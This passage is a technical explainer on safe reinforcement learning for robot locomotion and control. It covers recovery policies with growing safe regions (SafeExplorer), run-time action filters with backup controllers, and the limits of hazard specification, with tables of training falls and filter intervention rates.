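A designer can draw a boundary well inside the viable states and hand control to a second policy whenever the agent crosses it, rather than relying on the agent to keep its distance. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *SafeExplorer* to reduce falls during training. The safe region contains all states within a set distance of the robot's upright pose, measured by height and tilt, and it starts small and grows as training proceeds. When the robot leaves the region, a separately trained recovery policy steers it back towards standing.

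The handover creates a problem for PPO, which assumes that the policy it is updating chose all the actions. Daneshmand and colleagues solve it by leaving the recovery steps out of the policy's gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{t:\,s_t \in \mathcal R} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\, G\Big].$$

$\mathcal R$ is the safe region and $G$ is the return of the whole run. The agent therefore learns from the consequences of leaving the region without receiving credit for the recovery policy's actions. An additional term trains it to imitate only successful recoveries.

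| Robot | Training falls, PPO | Training falls, SafeExplorer |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (in a version where falls end the episode) | 3,899 | 15 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 |
| Go1, a four-legged robot | 17,458 | 830 |

Switching off the recovery policy after training shows how much the agent has learned to protect itself. Without it, the SafeExplorer agent fell 90 times on Ant, compared with 939 times for PPO. On Go1 it fell 912 times, compared with 1,113 for PPO, so most of the protection there came from the recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues intend the recovery policy to stay active when the agent is in use.

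They also retrained the HalfCheetah agents with Gaussian noise added to every action, including those of the recovery policy. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten training runs.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Reward | Training falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 ± 542 | 1,659 ± 1,807 |

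The baseline of 164 falls is higher than the 15 in the previous table because these runs used a larger safe region. The spread across the ten runs is too wide to distinguish a noise level of 0.05 from no noise. At 0.10, reward clearly dropped, but the rise in falls is less certain. At 0.20, training failed. Daneshmand and colleagues note that noise at this level is comparable in size to the recovery policy's actions, so it can no longer correct errors reliably.

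This experiment didn't test PPO under the same noise, so it doesn't show whether recovery makes an agent less sensitive to noise than ordinary training does. The agents also trained with the noise, whereas a sensitivity test would add it only after training.

The method needs a good recovery policy from the start, and training that policy also causes falls. Counting those falls against a single training run shrinks the reduction from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1. On a two-legged walker, inadequate recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone.

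The size of the region also matters. On Ant, fixing the region at a quarter of its usual final size led to only 4 falls, but the agent scored 990 instead of 2,698.

### Filtering actions at run time

A run-time safety filter checks each action before the machine executes it and replaces any whose predicted result is too close to a hazard. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) combine such a filter with policies that choose both an action and how long to hold it. They test the policies on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that moves in a vertical plane.

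For the pendulum, the filter predicts the lean $q$ at the end of the holding time $\tau$:

$$\hat q = q + \tau\,\dot q + \tfrac12\,\tau^2\,\ddot q .$$

If the predicted lean exceeds 8.6 degrees, the filter hands control to a precomputed backup controller for 0.05 seconds, the shortest time allowed. Suppose the pendulum leans at 3 degrees and is tipping over at 20 degrees per second, and the policy proposes zero torque. Gravity accelerates the fall by about 45 degrees per second squared. If the filter predicts 0.4 seconds ahead, the predicted lean is $3 + 8 + 3.6 = 14.6$ degrees, so it rejects the action. If it predicts only 0.05 seconds ahead, the predicted lean is 4.1 degrees, so it accepts the action.

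The threshold leaves a margin because the motor can hold the pendulum at a lean of up to about 24 degrees, or 17 degrees if a constant torque equal to a quarter of the motor's maximum opposes the motor.

Haroon and colleagues added disturbances to the torque, force or thrust without telling the filter. They ran 100 episodes per condition and recorded how often the filter intervened:

| Disturbance | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Quadrotor |
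|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 0.02% | 1.0% |
| Weaker constant push | 26% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Stronger constant push | 89% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Stronger periodic push | 77% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Stronger random kicks | 42% | 0% | 1.0% |

No episode ended in failure, but under the stronger constant push (a quarter of the motor's maximum), the backup controller replaced the learned action in 89% of the pendulum's steps. The lack of failures there therefore reflects the backup controller more than the policy. The policy had learned to save communication by updating its command only about every 0.39 seconds, and the interventions shortened this interval to 0.08 seconds.

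The low figures for the quadrotor are not evidence of a good filter, because the disturbance changed the quadrotor's thrust, and therefore mainly its height, while the filter predicted its tilt.

The filter depends on a model of the machine near one known resting position. Haroon and colleagues prove that, in this simplified model, a backup action within the motor's limits never increases an energy-like measure of the deviation. The proof doesn't cover disturbances or large deviations. The guarantee failed for a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, because holding the backup action for the shortest allowed time can enlarge some deviations by about 19% per step. The learned policy never triggered the filter in the quadrotor tests, so they didn't show whether the filter would have worked.

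Combining a filter with an entropy bonus can remove the incentive to keep a distance from hazards. *SAFTER* (2026), which trains an agent together with a filter, bases the bonus on the actions the policy proposes before filtering. An agent beside a ledge could therefore choose evenly among four proposals and receive the full bonus of $\alpha\ln 4$, even if the filter replaced all four with the only viable action. *SAFTER* also penalizes the agent for corrections, which can restore some of the incentive.

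### Unknown hazards and narrow routes

All these methods need someone to specify the hazard as a penalty, a safe region or a threshold. If a designer lists falls as a hazard but forgets a glass on the table, knocking the glass over does not reduce the number of viable actions or trigger a filter.

A margin also usually lowers the nominal return, because safer routes tend to be longer. A high temperature can keep the agent from finishing the task, especially when the only route is narrow.

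Suppose an agent can stay in an open hall with four viable actions per state, or cross a ten-step ledge with only one viable action per step. The far side has a reward $R$ and another open hall. With $\gamma = 0.95$, staying is worth $27.7\,\alpha$, and crossing is worth $0.95^{10}(R + 27.7\,\alpha)$. Crossing is better only if $R$ exceeds about $18.6\,\alpha$. A designer can lower the temperature $\alpha$ until the agent crosses, but the ledge still has only one viable action per step, so any perturbation that changes the move causes a fall. Making the crossing safer requires a more precise motor or a change to the ledge.
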